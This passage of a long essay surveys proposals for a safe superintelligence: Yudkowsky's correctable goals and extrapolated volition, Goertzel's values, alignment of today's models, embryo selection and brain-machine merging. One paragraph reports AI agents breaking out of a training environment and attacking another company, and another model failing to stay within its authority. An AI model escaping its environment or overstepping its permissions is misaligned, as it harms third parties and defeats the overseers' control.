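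The difficulty is making the machine keep learning that standard while it rewrites itself. An ordinary goal-seeking machine won't let anyone change its goal because, as the paperclip calculation shows, a machine with a different goal will make fewer paperclips. If designers make the goal easy to change, the machine may accidentally lose it in one of its own upgrades. Yudkowsky describes the problem as making a goal correctable in a way that the machine will preserve through every change to its own code.

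He proposed in *Creating Friendly AI* that the machine treat its current goal as a hypothesis about its real goal, which lies outside the machine, in what its makers meant or should have meant. The machine would treat everything the programmers tell it as evidence about that real goal. He called this external reference semantics.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine gives a 60% probability to the theory that its makers want people to smile, and 40% to the theory that they want people to live well. It plans to paralyse everyone's faces into a grin, and a programmer objects. If the objection is nine times as likely under the second theory as under the first, the machine should raise the probability of the second to about 86%, and it drops the plan. The machine has a reason to welcome the objection, because it would otherwise have pursued what was probably the wrong goal. For the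 same reason, it should design any successor to respond to objections too.

The machine also has to recognise bad evidence of what its makers intended. Under what Yudkowsky called causal validity semantics, it would examine how each part of its goal came about. It would disregard a line of code that came from a typing error, or an order that a programmer gave because the machine had tricked him, since neither reflects what the makers really intended. Yudkowsky wanted this to extend to the whole design. If somebody later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a different philosophy, an ideal machine would redesign itself to follow that book.

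This is an elegant answer to the problem of a machine that defends its first goal, but it works only while the machine is suitably unsure. If it had begun 99.9% confident that its makers wanted smiles, the same objection would leave it about 99% confident, and it would go ahead. So the designers have to get the initial uncertainty and the rules about what counts as evidence right, and the machine uses both to judge every other correction. The proposal also assumes that engineers can find and label the program's goals.

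### What humanity would want

If a friendly machine treats its goal as a hypothesis, there must be a true goal for the hypothesis to describe. Yudkowsky objects to many people's first suggestion, a short list of moral principles, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Suppose there are 245 and a programmer transfers only ten. The machine will then pursue those ten at the expense of the other 235, and might, for instance, keep us from all harm by taking away our liberty. If the programmer picked the wrong ten, a list provides no way to discover the mistake.

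He proposed instead that the machine work out our coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and were more like what it wishes to be. In his basic example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a more important sense Fred wants box B, so a helper who knows where the diamond is wouldn't be helping him by handing him box A.

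The extrapolation extends this idea in several steps:

1. The machine builds a model of each person's mind, in as much detail as it needs for the later steps.
2. It asks what that person would want if she knew the relevant facts, as Fred would want box B.
3. It asks what she would want after thinking for longer, or with a better brain.
4. It takes account of who she wishes she were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, then killing Steve is no part of his volition.
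5. It lets the modelled people grow up together and influence one another, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
6. It looks for wishes on which the results agree, and acts on those.

At each step the machine counts only the desires a person would want it to count, and it can revise the method itself if people would prefer another.

Suppose seven of ten villagers want to cut down an old wood, enough to win a vote. Five of them think its air causes a fever that actually comes from the village well. One wants to spite a neighbour who loves the wood, but wishes he weren't so spiteful. The seventh would quite like the timber. The other three villagers badly want to keep the wood. The machine considers what the villagers would want if they knew the facts and were the people they wish to be. The first five and the spiteful man would then no longer want to cut down the wood.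 Only one villager would still want it cut down, and only mildly, while three would strongly want to keep it and all ten would want to be rid of the fever. So the machine would fix the well and leave the wood alone, though hardly anyone had asked it to do this.

The example is easy because the villagers mostly disagreed about facts. For harder cases, Yudkowsky describes three things that can make an extrapolation less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated wish to you as you are now, and it ranges from wishes you would agree with at once to wishes you would find incomprehensible.

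Where people still disagree, he would weigh preferences by their strength and clarity, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but if a clear wish counted five times as much as a muddled one and a strong wish twice as much as a weak one, the 10% would win by 100 to 60. He also makes it easier to forbid things than to require them. If our distant descendants have an 80% chance of adoring cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, though it probably should stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes. When the forecast becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

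Two days after he wrote these rules, Yudkowsky demoted them. He now thought they made it too hard for humanity to get away from the programmers' first attempt, since abolishing the rules would itself take a great deal of agreement. He came to see the extrapolation as a starting procedure for finding out what should replace it, which might be a constitution, a different kind of AI, or nothing at all. The balancing rules might then belong to whatever came next. This gives humanity more freedom, but it leaves open how the starting procedure should settle its first serious disagreement, which could affect how all later ones are settled.

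### Whose wishes, and would they agree?

Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone then alive, about six billion people, and to give the programmers no larger vote than anyone else. He tested this with a thought experiment about terrorists who are writing a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a mistake. He would advise them to distrust their present opinions and consult the whole world, so he thinks he has to do the same. The argument works for people who are willing to follow a rule they would also want their enemies to follow, but someone who wants to own the world can ignore it.

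Pearce's pig would have no vote because only human wishes would be extrapolated. Yudkowsky answers that those wishes could extend citizenship to other animals, such as chimpanzees, in the next round. The pig's safety would therefore depend entirely on whether better-informed people would be ashamed of factory farms.

Yudkowsky worries about what would happen to infants if a machine extrapolated each person's volition separately, as a libertarian might prefer. A six-month-old may have no wish to become an adult human, so a machine that followed only the infant's volition might turn the infant into something else. He also argues that starting with a collective procedure is safer, because people could use it to switch to an individual one, whereas nobody in an individual procedure would have the power to change the rules for everyone.

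More troubling, people's wishes might converge on something bad. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of humanity would turn out to care about fairness. The other 80% might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since this would do the 80% no harm. He concedes that his proposal doesn't rule this out, but he refuses to add a bill of rights. He thinks a programmer who fixes the result in advance has in effect taken over the world, and he expects that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

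He would give the programmers a veto. They could refuse to go ahead, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. They could shut the machine down but not steer it. If the judge said no, they could try another starting point, such as an idealized human with a push towards altruism. He would allow only about three attempts, and thinks needing many more would show incompetence. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

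But Yudkowsky also guarantees that a good future will contain something that horrifies us. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have welcomed the end of slavery but recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge in that position could easily veto a better world than his own. If he instead overlooks whatever shocks him, he may approve a future that includes torture. The veto is still worth having because it should catch the crudest disasters, such as a plan to fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. It is much less useful for telling moral progress from moral decay, where the machine's forecast would most need checking.

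### Could anyone specify it?

Goertzel raised an early version of this question a few months before Yudkowsky published the full proposal. He was discussing Yudkowsky's older idea that a machine should embody "humaneness", meaning what we humans wish we were. Goertzel pointed out that different ways of combining people's wishes might give different answers. Most people consider belief in God a good part of human nature, but Goertzel thinks it has done great harm and doesn't want to pass it on to machines. A defender could say that the machine should work out what wiser humans would wish, but somebody would then have to define "wiser".

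Extrapolation can handle the religious example. If there is no God, people who knew more would stop believing in one, and if there is, Goertzel's view needs correcting. Yudkowsky accepts that a definition of wisdom can't be circular. But a machine can first ask how we would define wisdom if we knew more and thought faster, and then use that definition to ask the question again. If the answers stop changing, nobody needs to define wisdom at the start.

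Yudkowsky admits that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, but this doesn't worry him as long as the outcome is good. The approach is less neutral than it sounds, because the programmers would choose the procedure that turns votes into answers, even though they would have no extra vote on any question.

Yudkowsky didn't ask for an exact result, which nobody could compute. It might be enough for the machine to be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. Predictions about a whole population can be reliable even when predictions about each member aren't, as in opinion polling. He was less sure about another difficulty, and asked readers to come back to him about it in a year. A model that predicted a person's moral growth in enough detail might itself be conscious,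 so the machine could create and delete billions of people to find out what we want. If designers forbid conscious models, the forecast may become biased, especially on the question of what counts as conscious.

The essay acknowledged that it described a goal without explaining how to build a machine with that goal, and almost all of the engineering plan is still missing. It is nevertheless useful as a standard because it explains why giving people what they ask for can fail them, and why a machine's designers shouldn't permanently build in their own opinions.

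### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel would start with a few broad values and let the machine work out what they imply. The first is happiness. He thinks happiness alone might lead to a universe consisting of one enormous wave of pleasure, with nobody to think or do anything. So he adds growth, by which he means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

A machine that valued only joy and growth might still get rid of us, because we aren't very happy and our atoms could be used for something more interesting. Goertzel therefore adds choice as a third value. Conscious beings should be free to decide their own futures, even if they choose to be miserable or not to grow. He calls the combination Voluntary Joyous Growth and thinks compassion follows from it, because a machine that respects an unhappy mind's choices has a reason to help that mind instead of replacing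 it.

How safe this would make us depends on the weights, since he doesn't treat choice as an absolute right. The invented scores below compare two uses of the Earth's matter on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Use of the Earth | Happiness | Growth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to humans | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Convert it into new minds | 9 | 10 | 3 |

If the three values count equally, the new minds win by 22 points to 16. Humans keep the Earth only if choice gets more than half of the total weight, with happiness and growth sharing the rest. Goertzel says that human choices would count, but that when two beings' wills conflict, the machine should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. Humans would therefore tend to lose to beings that are happier and grow faster.

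He considered a version that would protect humans better by putting choice first and using the other values only to settle conflicts. He prefers the original because under the stricter rule everyone might choose to play video games alone forever, unhappy and learning nothing. Many people will feel that they should be free to make that choice.

Goertzel's values are easier to state than Yudkowsky's procedure, and they don't require a simulation of humanity. But someone still has to define happiness and growth precisely enough for a superintelligence to maximize them, and humanity gets no later chance to reject the definitions. Goertzel trusts his own principle more than the average of human opinion, and admits that this may look "bizarrely egomaniacal". Even if he is right about the principle, he may have no answer for people who never agreed to it.

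### Values in today's AI

The AI that companies have built since looks quite different from what either man had in mind. Engineers train a language model to predict huge amounts of human text, then train it further towards the behaviour they want, using examples, ratings and written principles. They don't write a goal into it. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models on a document of values it calls a constitution. The resulting values are spread across billions of numbers, and engineers can't inspect the program to see which goal it has.

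Training on human writing has helped with one of the old problems. A language model can explain why paralysing people's faces into grins wouldn't make them happy, so it has much of the understanding that Yudkowsky hoped for in 2001. But a model can represent what we value without being motivated by it, as a con artist can. Optimists can reasonably say that a mind trained on human writing starts closer to human values than a system with random goals would. Its good answers about ethics, though, can't show how firmly it would hold those values under pressure or after redesigning itself.

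Some researchers now aim for less than friendliness. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with quite alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He is responding to the pessimism of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His plan is to influence what AI systems want and what they can do, well enough that people can use the systems' work to make the next generation safer. Under this plan, these systems needn't share our deepest values, and nobody has to extrapolate what humanity would want.

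This is a more realistic target than a machine we could safely let loose for ever, but it makes the optimistic case depend on each generation of AI being safe enough to help with the next. It also means that a safe AI is only as benevolent as the people who instruct it. Yudkowsky himself came to favour stopping AI development and making humans more intelligent first.

The events of 2026 suggest that even the modest target is hard to hit. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had broken out of a training environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* cites the journalist Fareed Zakaria's explanation that OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful, and that these good qualities led them to break in. Anthropic and Google also reported incidents of their own. In September, according to the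 *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

As Pinker would predict, these agents showed no drive to dominate, but they still crossed boundaries because doing so seemed useful for the task. That supports the narrow version of instrumental convergence. It is poor evidence for the grander version, since breaking into a computer to do better on a test is not a sign of trying to run the world. Arepo objects to reading the Hugging Face attack as confirmation of the old theory. But the agents ignored the limits on what they were allowed to do without any plan for world conquest, and a superintelligence that ignored such limits could do far more damage before anyone corrected it.

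## Could biology make humans superintelligent?

Most humans already care about other people at least some of the time, so making humans smarter is one way around the problem of giving a machine good values. The most ambitious version of this plan is what Pearce calls the biointelligence explosion, in which humans and their software evolve together. Companies already sell a much more modest service, a test that ranks embryos by predicted IQ.

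### Pearce's loop

Pearce, in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, starts with the germline, the DNA that parents pass on to their children. Parents would first choose among embryos, then enhance particular genes, and eventually design whole genomes. Each generation would be cleverer than the last and better at designing the next. But Pearce concedes that, because human generations are long, the gains would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" to build up, and he doesn't count this as a singularity.

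The intelligence explosion Pearce predicts therefore depends on adults editing the cells of their own bodies. A person would use narrow AI, software that is good at one kind of task, to simulate a change to her genome, adjust it and simulate it again. She would then insert the new genes and use her improved brain and newer software to plan the next change. Pearce thinks most people could do this without understanding DNA, just as most people use computers without being able to read machine code. He also expects people to grow extra neurons from stem cells and reshape their skulls to make room for them.

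In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that neurons use in learning. The mice learned better but also seem to have become more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who copied this edit could add a second one to dull the pain. The second edit might require a third, and he relies on software to keep track of the combinations. Tsien's mice had the extra genes from the start of their lives, so the experiment doesn't show that the same change would help an adult.

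The loop also needs a way to tell whether an edit worked. Pearce admits that proper trials in such a long-lived species would take decades and be hard to interpret, because everyone except an identical twin has a unique genome. He expects enthusiasts to experiment on themselves instead. They might notice a huge improvement but would probably miss a small one. The geneticist Sasha Gusev points out in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that one person's IQ score changes by an average of 8 points between two tests a month apart. If each edit adds a point or two, a self-experimenter can't distinguish that gain from the usual variation between tests.

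Simulations accurate enough to replace the trials would solve this problem. But software that could predict how a changed genome would alter a whole human mind would be doing most of the research, so the pace would depend more on progress in AI than on the intelligence of the edited humans.

### Choosing an embryo

During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs and usually implant one embryo at a time. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. This doesn't change the embryo's DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

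The average gain in IQ, compared with picking an embryo at random, is:

gain = 15 × (expected best of n embryos) × r × √½

The 15 is the number of IQ points in one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a trait varies. The second term is how far above average the best of n random draws tends to be, in standard deviations. The third, r, is the correlation between the score and intelligence, from 0 for a useless predictor to 1 for a perfect one. The last term is needed because siblings have only half as much genetic variance among them as the population does. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation of their scores is √½, or about 0.71, times the population's.

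With a correlation of 0.40, the formula gives these results:

| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.8 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of embryos adds less than the one before. A better genetic score would increase the gain in direct proportion to its correlation with intelligence, but there is a limit to how good the score can get. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which uses 2016 data, estimated that choosing among ten embryos with a score that captured all the information in common genetic variants would add about 9 IQ points.

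If gains held steady at 6.5 points per generation, adding 105 points would take about 16 generations, or 400 years. This is consistent with Pearce's "hundreds" of years.

Companies can make the gain from embryo selection sound larger by comparing the best embryo with the worst. In September 2026, the American start-up Nucleus Genomics announced that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the 14 points are the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have picked at random gain half of that, about 7 points. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, which means a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points, which is consistent with the company's claim.

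Real couples would gain less, because many have fewer than ten embryos and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern calculated that using the 2016 scores to choose among ten embryos could have gained about 3 points, but once he included these losses, the gain fell to 0.39 points for one group of IVF patients and 0.68 for another. The same proportional cut would reduce 6.5 points to about 0.8 to 1.5. Younger couples without fertility problems might do considerably better.

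Even a few IQ points would matter if enough people gained them. If every child in a generation gained 6.5 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share with an IQ of 160 or more would rise nearly sixfold, from about one in 32,000 to one in 5,500. That could noticeably speed up a country's research. But only 2–3% of American babies are conceived through IVF.

### Do the scores work?

Early polygenic scores for intelligence had a serious flaw, which was that they could mistake the effects of family background for the effects of genes. Researchers build a score by comparing the DNA and test results of huge numbers of people, most of them unrelated. If a variant happens to be common in prosperous families, whose children do well for other reasons, it will look like a variant for intelligence. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* describes the evidence of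 such family-level effects as strongest for cognitive and educational traits. These effects do not help in choosing an embryo, since all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same family.

Researchers can get around this by comparing siblings, because each child inherits a random selection of their parents' variants. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, published in April 2026, tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British research database, and 736 pairs in an American study of children aged nine and ten. In the British sample, the score's standardized effect on test results was 0.41 across the population and 0.36 within families, or nearly 90% as large. The American figures were 0.38 and 0.36.

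The researchers then corrected for the tests' inaccuracy. The Biobank test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects the results. The correction raised the correlations within families to 0.46 in Britain and 0.41 in America, or 0.45 combined. For ten embryos, the formula gives 7.3 points with a correlation of 0.45 and 5.8 with the uncorrected British figure. Parents presumably care about a child's ability and not her luck on a short test, so the correction is reasonable if the test measures general intelligence and not mainly skill with words and numbers. A separate analysis that combined several tests gave a similar correlation of 0.44.

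All the authors work for Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, and own shares in it. NPR (2026) lists IQ among the traits the company screens for. Herasight hasn't disclosed exactly how it calculates the score, so nobody outside the company can verify its accuracy. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the authors disclosed this. The authors repeated their analysis with a score built from public data. The result supports the finding that most of the effect remains within families, but it doesn't confirm how well the commercial score performs.

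Geneticists had raised several objections before the study came out. In early 2022, the European Society of Human Genetics objected that there was no evidence such scores could predict complex diseases in unborn children (Genetic Literacy Project, *‘Unproven and unethical’*, 2022). Francesca Forzano of the society said that genetic variation within a single family is too limited to make the scores useful (quoted in BioEdge, 2025). She is right that the variation is limited, but the formula already allows for this with the √½, and some gain remains.

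Gusev accepts that selection could have some effect. Using an estimate that genetic differences between siblings explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ, he calculated that choosing among ten embryos with even the best possible score would gain only about 6 points. This is close to Herasight's result, since an uncorrected effect of 0.36 means the score explains about 13%. Gusev and Herasight disagree more about whether 6 or 7 points is a lot than about the size of the gain.

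Gusev also describes a result that nobody has satisfactorily explained. In one analysis of UK Biobank, genetic variants associated with higher intelligence in their carriers tended to be associated with lower intelligence in the carriers' children, apart from any effect of inheriting the variants. The correlation between the two kinds of effect was −0.59. Gusev thinks the studies probably contain some unknown source of error, which may also affect the scores. He doesn't claim that the same gene really helps a child directly and harms her through her parents.

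Selecting embryos by a score can raise average intelligence even if the score is a poor guide to any particular choice. If score and intelligence have a correlation of 0.44 among siblings, the sibling with the higher score will be the more intelligent about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nucleus's estimate of the average gain could therefore be right even though the advertising industry's watchdog found, as Freedom Bunker reports, that the company had not shown it could identify the highest-IQ embryo in a group. Nucleus said it would appeal.

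The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening is unproven and that doctors should not yet use it. The first baby chosen with a polygenic score was born in 2020, so nobody can yet compare selected children's adult abilities with the predictions. The sibling studies make it likely that the gain is real, but its size is still only a prediction.

### Breeding in a dish

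To get far beyond 10 points, selection would need many rounds. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would fit these rounds into the laboratory instead of waiting for each generation to grow up:

1. Take cells from a group of donors and turn them into stem cells.
2. Grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells, and fertilize the eggs.
3. Score the embryos and keep the best.
4. Turn cells from those embryos back into stem cells, and repeat.
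5. Implant an embryo from the last round.

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated the possible gains in a 2014 paper on embryo selection. They assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which in the formula above means a correlation of about 0.71. They estimated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos and 18.8 from choosing the best of a hundred. For repeated rounds of choosing the best one in ten, they expected diminishing returns, so they gave only upper limits of 65 points after five rounds and 130 after ten. Scaling those limits down to a correlation of 0.40 gives roughly 37 and 74 points, which would still be enormous gains.

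Biologists have bred live mice from eggs grown out of stem cells, but they can't yet reliably take human cells through the whole cycle. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is epigenetic. DNA carries chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses, and an embryo won't develop properly unless the egg and sperm have the right ones. Scientists don't fully understand which marks are right or how to produce them.

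In 2016 Gwern thought iterated selection was more than ten years away and might not be feasible for decades. He also pointed out that people had long expected human cloning, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Even one round of selection with lab-grown eggs would help, because parents could have hundreds of embryos to choose from instead of five or ten. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls such eggs a priority.

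Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, because he believes that nobody alive now is able to make advanced AI safe. His survey opens with a table comparing the methods, but he calls it a "table of made-up numbers", so it isn't evidence for any of them. He later calculates the effect of using selection to raise a polygenic score by ten standard deviations. A score that explains 12% of the variance in intelligence has a correlation of about 0.35 with it, which he rounds down to one third. Intelligence would then rise by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. By the same reasoning, his goal of seven standard deviations would require raising the score by 21 standard deviations.

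### Editing embryos and adults

In principle, scientists could skip the rounds of breeding by editing one embryo, changing hundreds of genetic variants to the versions associated with higher intelligence. If each edit added, say, a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 correct edits, without serious damage elsewhere in the genome.

Polygenic scores don't identify which variants to edit. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a variant can predict intelligence only because it usually sits near another that affects intelligence. Embryo selection still works, since the embryo gets both variants, but editing only the first would achieve nothing. As Gwern notes, researchers generally don't know which variants are the causes, and editing can also damage cells.

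A Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited twin girls as embryos, but he targeted only one gene, which affects HIV infection. Anomaly says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". Another approach is to build a whole genome from chemicals, which would allow any combination of variants. In 2016 Gwern estimated that this would cost about a billion dollars and take more than 15 years.

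None of these methods would make anyone now alive more intelligent. Embryo selection wouldn't raise even the child's intelligence, since it only determines which possible child is born. The hope that people could raise their own intelligence depends on methods that work on adults, as does Pearce's fast loop.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that gene editing in adults could raise IQ by at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points, and calls even that optimistic. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is growing and are no longer active in adults. Adults are also past some periods of childhood learning, and many of their brain cells would never receive the edits. Scientists have no good way to deliver hundreds of edits throughout a living brain, and the editing tools could damage the DNA of cells that the patient can't replace.

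He also considers other treatments for adults. Doctors might find the signals that make a child's brain so good at learning and switch them on again, or transplant more than a hundred million lab-grown neurons. He hasn't looked into the first idea enough to know whether it makes sense. The second would need risky surgery, and the new cells might not connect usefully with the old ones. Brain implants face different obstacles. For now, the methods that could raise intelligence the most work only on people who haven't been born yet.

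### Beyond the human range

Extreme forecasts rely on a simple statistical argument. Suppose that a thousand genetic variants affect intelligence equally, that nothing else affects it, and that everyone has an even chance of getting the better version of each. An average person would have 500 of the better versions. Someone four standard deviations above average, about one person in 32,000, would have only 563, and someone seven standard deviations above would have 611. So an unusually good collection of common variants, without any new ones, might be enough to produce a genome beyond anything in history.

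This works only if the effects keep adding up, as they seem to do fairly well within the normal range. Herasight's researchers found no sign that their score's effect depended on how rich, educated or quarrelsome a child's parents were. This is some evidence that genes and upbringing contribute separately, but it doesn't show how hundreds of favourable variants would work together in one brain. If many of them helped in the same way, for instance by making neurons connect more readily, fifty might be useful but a hundred might cause seizures.

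A person with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above average, would be about one in a trillion. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been one for researchers to study. Psychologists also set the IQ scale by ranking people against one another, so a score of 205 would measure how rare a person was but not what she could do.

Evolution gives another reason for caution. Under what Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law, if a simple change would make us cleverer at no cost, natural selection should already have made it. He has several good replies. Some of the old costs, such as the extra food a brain would need, hardly matter now. We might also accept having fewer descendants in return for more intelligence, a trade that natural selection would never favour. These replies show why improvement is possible, but someone would still have to find out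 which costs remain.

Turkheimer, a behavioural geneticist, gives a practical version of this warning in *The New Eugenics Companies*. Animal breeders who select for one trait often change others, sometimes with deadly results. Among the American children in Herasight's study, however, higher scores were mostly associated with good things, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, and not with more autistic traits. But this analysis did not compare siblings, so family circumstances may explain some of the benefits. When the researchers compared siblings in Britain, the higher-scoring ones were somewhat healthier and better educated, but no happier.

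In *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Alexander responds to worries about side effects, such as the fact that some genetic variants associated with intelligence are also associated with anorexia. He declares a conflict of interest concerning Herasight. He argues that if your child came top of her class and got into Harvard, you wouldn't be upset that her risk of anorexia was slightly higher. Selection only picks from the children you might have had anyway, so he sees no reason to react differently. This argument is convincing for a gain of 7 points but doesn't extend to a gain of 100, because no parents have ever had such a child by chance.

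The scores also work less well for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe, because most of the data come from Europeans. Herasight's score kept 66% of its effect in African Americans, which would reduce a gain of 6.5 points to about 4.3. The historian Emily Merchant says in a UC Davis article that the latest score for years of schooling explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour.

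This drop occurs partly because the correlation between markers and the variants that affect the trait differs between populations. Iterated selection could have the same problem, since each round would shuffle the DNA and weaken that correlation. A score that worked for ordinary Europeans might therefore become less accurate as the embryos became more unusual, and the scientists wouldn't find out until the children grew up.

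If scientists learn to grow human eggs and sperm reliably, they could probably produce more people as able as the cleverest who have ever lived, but those people would not be superintelligent. To reach superintelligence by genetics alone, the effects of gene variants would have to keep adding up far beyond the range anyone has measured.

### Is it eugenics?

The most common moral objection to embryo selection, which Turkheimer makes in his title, is that it is eugenics. In the twentieth century, eugenicists used claims about heredity to justify sterilizing people by force and, in Nazi Germany, murdering them. Critics think tests that promise better babies rank human lives in the same way. *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, written by a geneticist for Truthout, argues that genetic screening devalues disabled people by implying a biological standard for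 a good life. Pearce does little to ease this concern when he asks what parent would want a "low-status depressive 'loser'".

Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, told Fortune that his work "has nothing to do with eugenics". In an interview quoted by Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*, he said that "best" meant using science to reduce the risk of disease. This is a weak answer from a company that advertised in the New York subway that "IQ is 50% genetic".

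A better reply is that the worst crimes of eugenics depended on coercion. Governments decided who could have children, whereas a couple who choose among their own embryos don't stop anyone else from having children. This difference makes the comparison with forced sterilization misleading, but it doesn't answer all of the critics' concerns. Martschenko and Trejo, in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, fear that people will come to see selected children as inherently better, and that others will face lower expectations and discrimination. This could happen even if the scores barely worked, as long as people believed in them.

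Parents may also feel they have little choice. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) argues that screening companies pressure them to help their children compete from the start of life. Where children compete for a fixed number of places at a famous university, 7 extra points for everyone would leave their chances unchanged. Women who didn't otherwise need IVF would have gone through weeks of hormones and minor surgery for nothing. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* adds that IVF raises the risks of high blood pressure in pregnancy and premature birth. But intelligence has benefits besides university admission, and one person's discovery of a cure can help everybody.

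The rich would get these advantages first. Alexander replies that they already buy tutors and better health care for their children, and that new technology tends to become cheaper. Reading a whole genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and now costs around $100. But he concedes that IVF costs about $15,000 in the United States and has hardly become cheaper in 25 years. Martschenko and Trejo want regulation, and note that Britain, Germany and France have banned polygenic selection, though with loopholes, while the United States has no specific rules.

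The moral problem is different for Benson-Tilsen's plan, because he wants geniuses for a public purpose. He accepts that a baby can't consent, and replies that designers could also make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. Pearce observes that every natural conception is also a genetic experiment without consent. This is a fair defence of parents who choose among embryos they would have had anyway. But a child designed to be seven standard deviations above average in intelligence would face dangers that no natural conception carries, and most of the expected benefit would go to other people.

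## Could people merge with machines, and would they survive it?

Most genetic methods would do nothing for adults, so anyone alive today who hopes to become superintelligent will probably need machines. The best-known plan is Kurzweil's, in which people add computing power to their brains until most of their thinking happens outside their skulls. A more drastic plan is to copy the whole brain into software. Engineers are a long way from doing either, and philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive the process.

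### Kurzweil's scheme

Kurzweil thinks the merger has already begun. When Fortune (2013) interviewed him, he described phones and other mental tools as "brain extenders" that mostly aren't attached to the brain yet. He now sees the smartphone as a barrier that slows our access to AI, as Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports. He expects people to remove the barrier in four steps:

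1. People get brain implants that let them control computers by thought.
2. Robots the size of blood cells enter the brain through its capillaries. In Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Kurzweil explains that such robots would also strengthen the immune system and create virtual reality from inside the nervous system.
3. The robots link the top layers of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, to an artificial neocortex running on computers elsewhere.
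4. The outside part grows until most thinking is non-biological. The journalist Miles reports that Kurzweil also expects people to back up their thoughts and memories.

The third step, which Kurzweil expects in the 2030s, is the one that would raise intelligence. He pictures the neocortex as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognizers. The lowest ones detect simple lines, higher ones detect letters and words, and the highest handle concepts such as irony. An artificial neocortex would add levels on top. He points out that *Homo sapiens* evolved the last time our ancestors gained extra neocortex, and that this time the new part wouldn't have to fit inside a skull.

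The outside part would come to dominate because computers improve much faster than brains. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil calculates that the computing power a dollar buys had grown about 11,200-fold since 2005. Suppose a woman starts with an artificial cortex that does 1% as much computing as her brain. After another improvement of the same size, the same money would buy one that did 112 times as much as her brain, which would then be doing less than 1% of the total computing.

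In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil hopes that merging will make AI "an extension of ourselves" instead of a competitor (quoted in Goodreads, *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*). But if an artificial cortex does 99% of a person's thinking, its goals matter at least as much as hers. If its designers got its values slightly wrong, it could change what she wanted, and she might experience the new wishes as her own. So merging doesn't avoid the problem of giving machines good values.

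### What implants can do now

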